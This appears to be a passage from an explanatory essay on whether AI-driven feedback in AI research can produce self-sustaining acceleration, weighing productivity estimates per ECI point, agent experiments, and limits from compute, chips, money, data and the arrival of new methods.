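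The best available estimate is that productivity rises about 9% for each point a model's score rises. In a survey published with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. In February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its programming tool Claude Code, studies had not clearly shown any gain. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. Reaching the threshold for hyperbolic growth would have taken about a tenfold gain over the same 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration but appear to be strengthening.

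That conclusion depends heavily on the assumed return to research. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of algorithmic progress, and each implies a different threshold if research effort still triples every year:

| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | What it covers | Return to research | Gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold a year | pre-training of the largest models | 0.8 | 18% |
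| 3-fold a year | pre-training | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold a year | all of training | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold a year | all of training | 2.1 | 7% |

The last estimate, which Anson Ho of Epoch AI published in February 2026, would put the reported 9% above the threshold. But the 9% is probably too high, because it comes from a fourfold gain that Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely an overestimate. Technical workers in a separate METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2–4% a point over the same 16 points.

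Researchers are also only one input to research. An estimate from 2024 put their pay at about a third of the cost of developing a model. If AI makes researchers four times as productive and they account for a third of the research input, total effort rises by a factor of 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. That works out to 3% per ECI point, well below every threshold in the table.

But an average over 16 points could hide a recent surge. If productivity had risen only 1.5-fold over the first ten points and the rest of the fourfold gain came with the last six, those six would have added more than 15% each. The loop could then have crossed the threshold while the average was still 9%. To detect this, researchers would need to measure productivity at several levels of AI ability, preferably by randomly assigning older and newer models to research teams.

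The companies' own figures suggest that they are using AI more in research. Anthropic compared Claude's choices in AI research with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by AI models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

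None of these figures measures how much faster research progresses. More code doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries, and OpenAI's figure measures an input to research. If the extra computing increased research effort faster than it increased progress, it would lower the estimated return to research.

METR tested the effect of extra spending more directly by having AI agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at an estimated $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents' curve is what one would expect if they quickly use up the easy ideas. However, it comes from a single run, so it is weak evidence about AI agents in general.

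Evidence on overall progress is also mixed. METR found an acceleration at Anthropic, but Naam found slow growth on OpenAI's real research tasks. The acceleration at Anthropic may not be self-sustaining, because companies were adding people and chips throughout the period. To isolate the feedback, an analyst would need to know how much of the gain would have remained without the added people and chips.

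### Why one limit need not be a ceiling

People who expect an S-curve often point to limits on power, memory chips, money or data. Any of these limits could slow AI progress, but whether ability levels off depends on how easily developers can replace the scarce input.

In the simplest model, ability depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Training compute has grown 4- to 5-fold a year, which adds 9 to 10 points a year to the ECI at the conversion rate Cunningham and colleagues use. A threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency adds another 7. If a shortage of power or memory chips stopped the growth in training compute and nothing else changed, the ECI would still rise by about 7 points a year rather than plateau, which is close to its pace before the 2024 acceleration.

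The slowdown would probably be worse than that, because researchers also need computing power to find better algorithms. In 2024, only about 10% of OpenAI's computing for research and development went to final training runs, and the rest went to experiments. Better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, and researchers can sometimes predict how a large model will perform from much smaller ones. Forethought thinks these savings might be enough to sustain fast progress on fixed hardware. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well researchers can replace experiments with more labour, but their results were inconclusive.

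Some algorithms may also help only when models keep getting larger. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which

ability = training compute × the smaller of algorithmic efficiency and training compute

Suppose training compute stays at 100. Raising algorithmic efficiency from 10 to 100 raises ability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing. A fixed supply of chips would then put a firm ceiling on ability. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that past algorithmic progress did favour large models, though less than in this example, perhaps because developers expected larger models and designed algorithms for them. With a fixed supply of chips, developers might look for different algorithms.

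Even without a shortage, the feedback can produce an S-curve if AI speeds up only part of the work. Suppose training has two steps that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that step's computing by a factor of ten reduces the total by 45%, but eliminating it entirely reduces the total only by half. Progress would accelerate at first and then stall until someone improved the other step. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt and think such spurts are likely, because AI will be better at some parts of model training than at others. A series of them would resemble the waves of a multi-logistic model.

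Money is a less rigid limit because better AI can earn more of it. Higher revenue pays for more chips and data, which improve AI further. On the estimates above, the loop through research has a strength of about 0.56 and would need a strength of 1 to sustain itself. The loops through revenue could supply the remaining 0.44, but nobody has good measurements of how much they contribute. They also work more slowly, because companies have to sell services and build data centres before they gain computing power. For now, investors fund much of the laboratories' spending, so it could fall if they lose confidence, even while AI keeps improving.

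Some types of data limit AI progress more than others. Filtering pre-training text may give only a one-time gain, but AI can help create exercises for reinforcement learning, so the supply of exercises can grow as AI improves. Creating exercises is harder for work whose quality a program can't check, so progress could accelerate in programming and mathematics while it levels off elsewhere.

Local opposition can also slow data-centre construction. In the United States, it led developers to cancel at least 20 projects in the first three months of 2026. If training compute remains important, such delays could weaken the feedback even if AI became very good at research.

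### Whether another method will arrive

If progress depends on a series of methods, someone has to find a new one before the old one levels off. This has happened several times in AI, most recently when reasoning models took over from ever larger pre-training runs. But those successes are a biased sample, because a field that runs out of methods stops growing, and people who study fields that are still growing see mostly successful replacements.

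The past successes also came while research effort was growing rapidly. Total staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. If staff tripled every year, there would be more than 2,000 times as many after seven years, so this source of growth can't last long. In industries from farming to semiconductors, economists have found that steady progress requires ever more research effort. If that also holds for AI, new methods will arrive less often once the workforce stops growing so fast, unless AI can take over much of the search for them.

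A hyperbola requires AI to be good at a particular kind of research. Making an existing training program faster gives a clear score within minutes or hours, which suits current AI agents. Judging a new network architecture is slower and more expensive. Cunningham and colleagues think AI research agents might make steady measurable gains while remaining less effective at major breakthroughs. They also describe how an agent could still make a breakthrough, by happening to discover a much more efficient way to learn while trying to raise a benchmark score.
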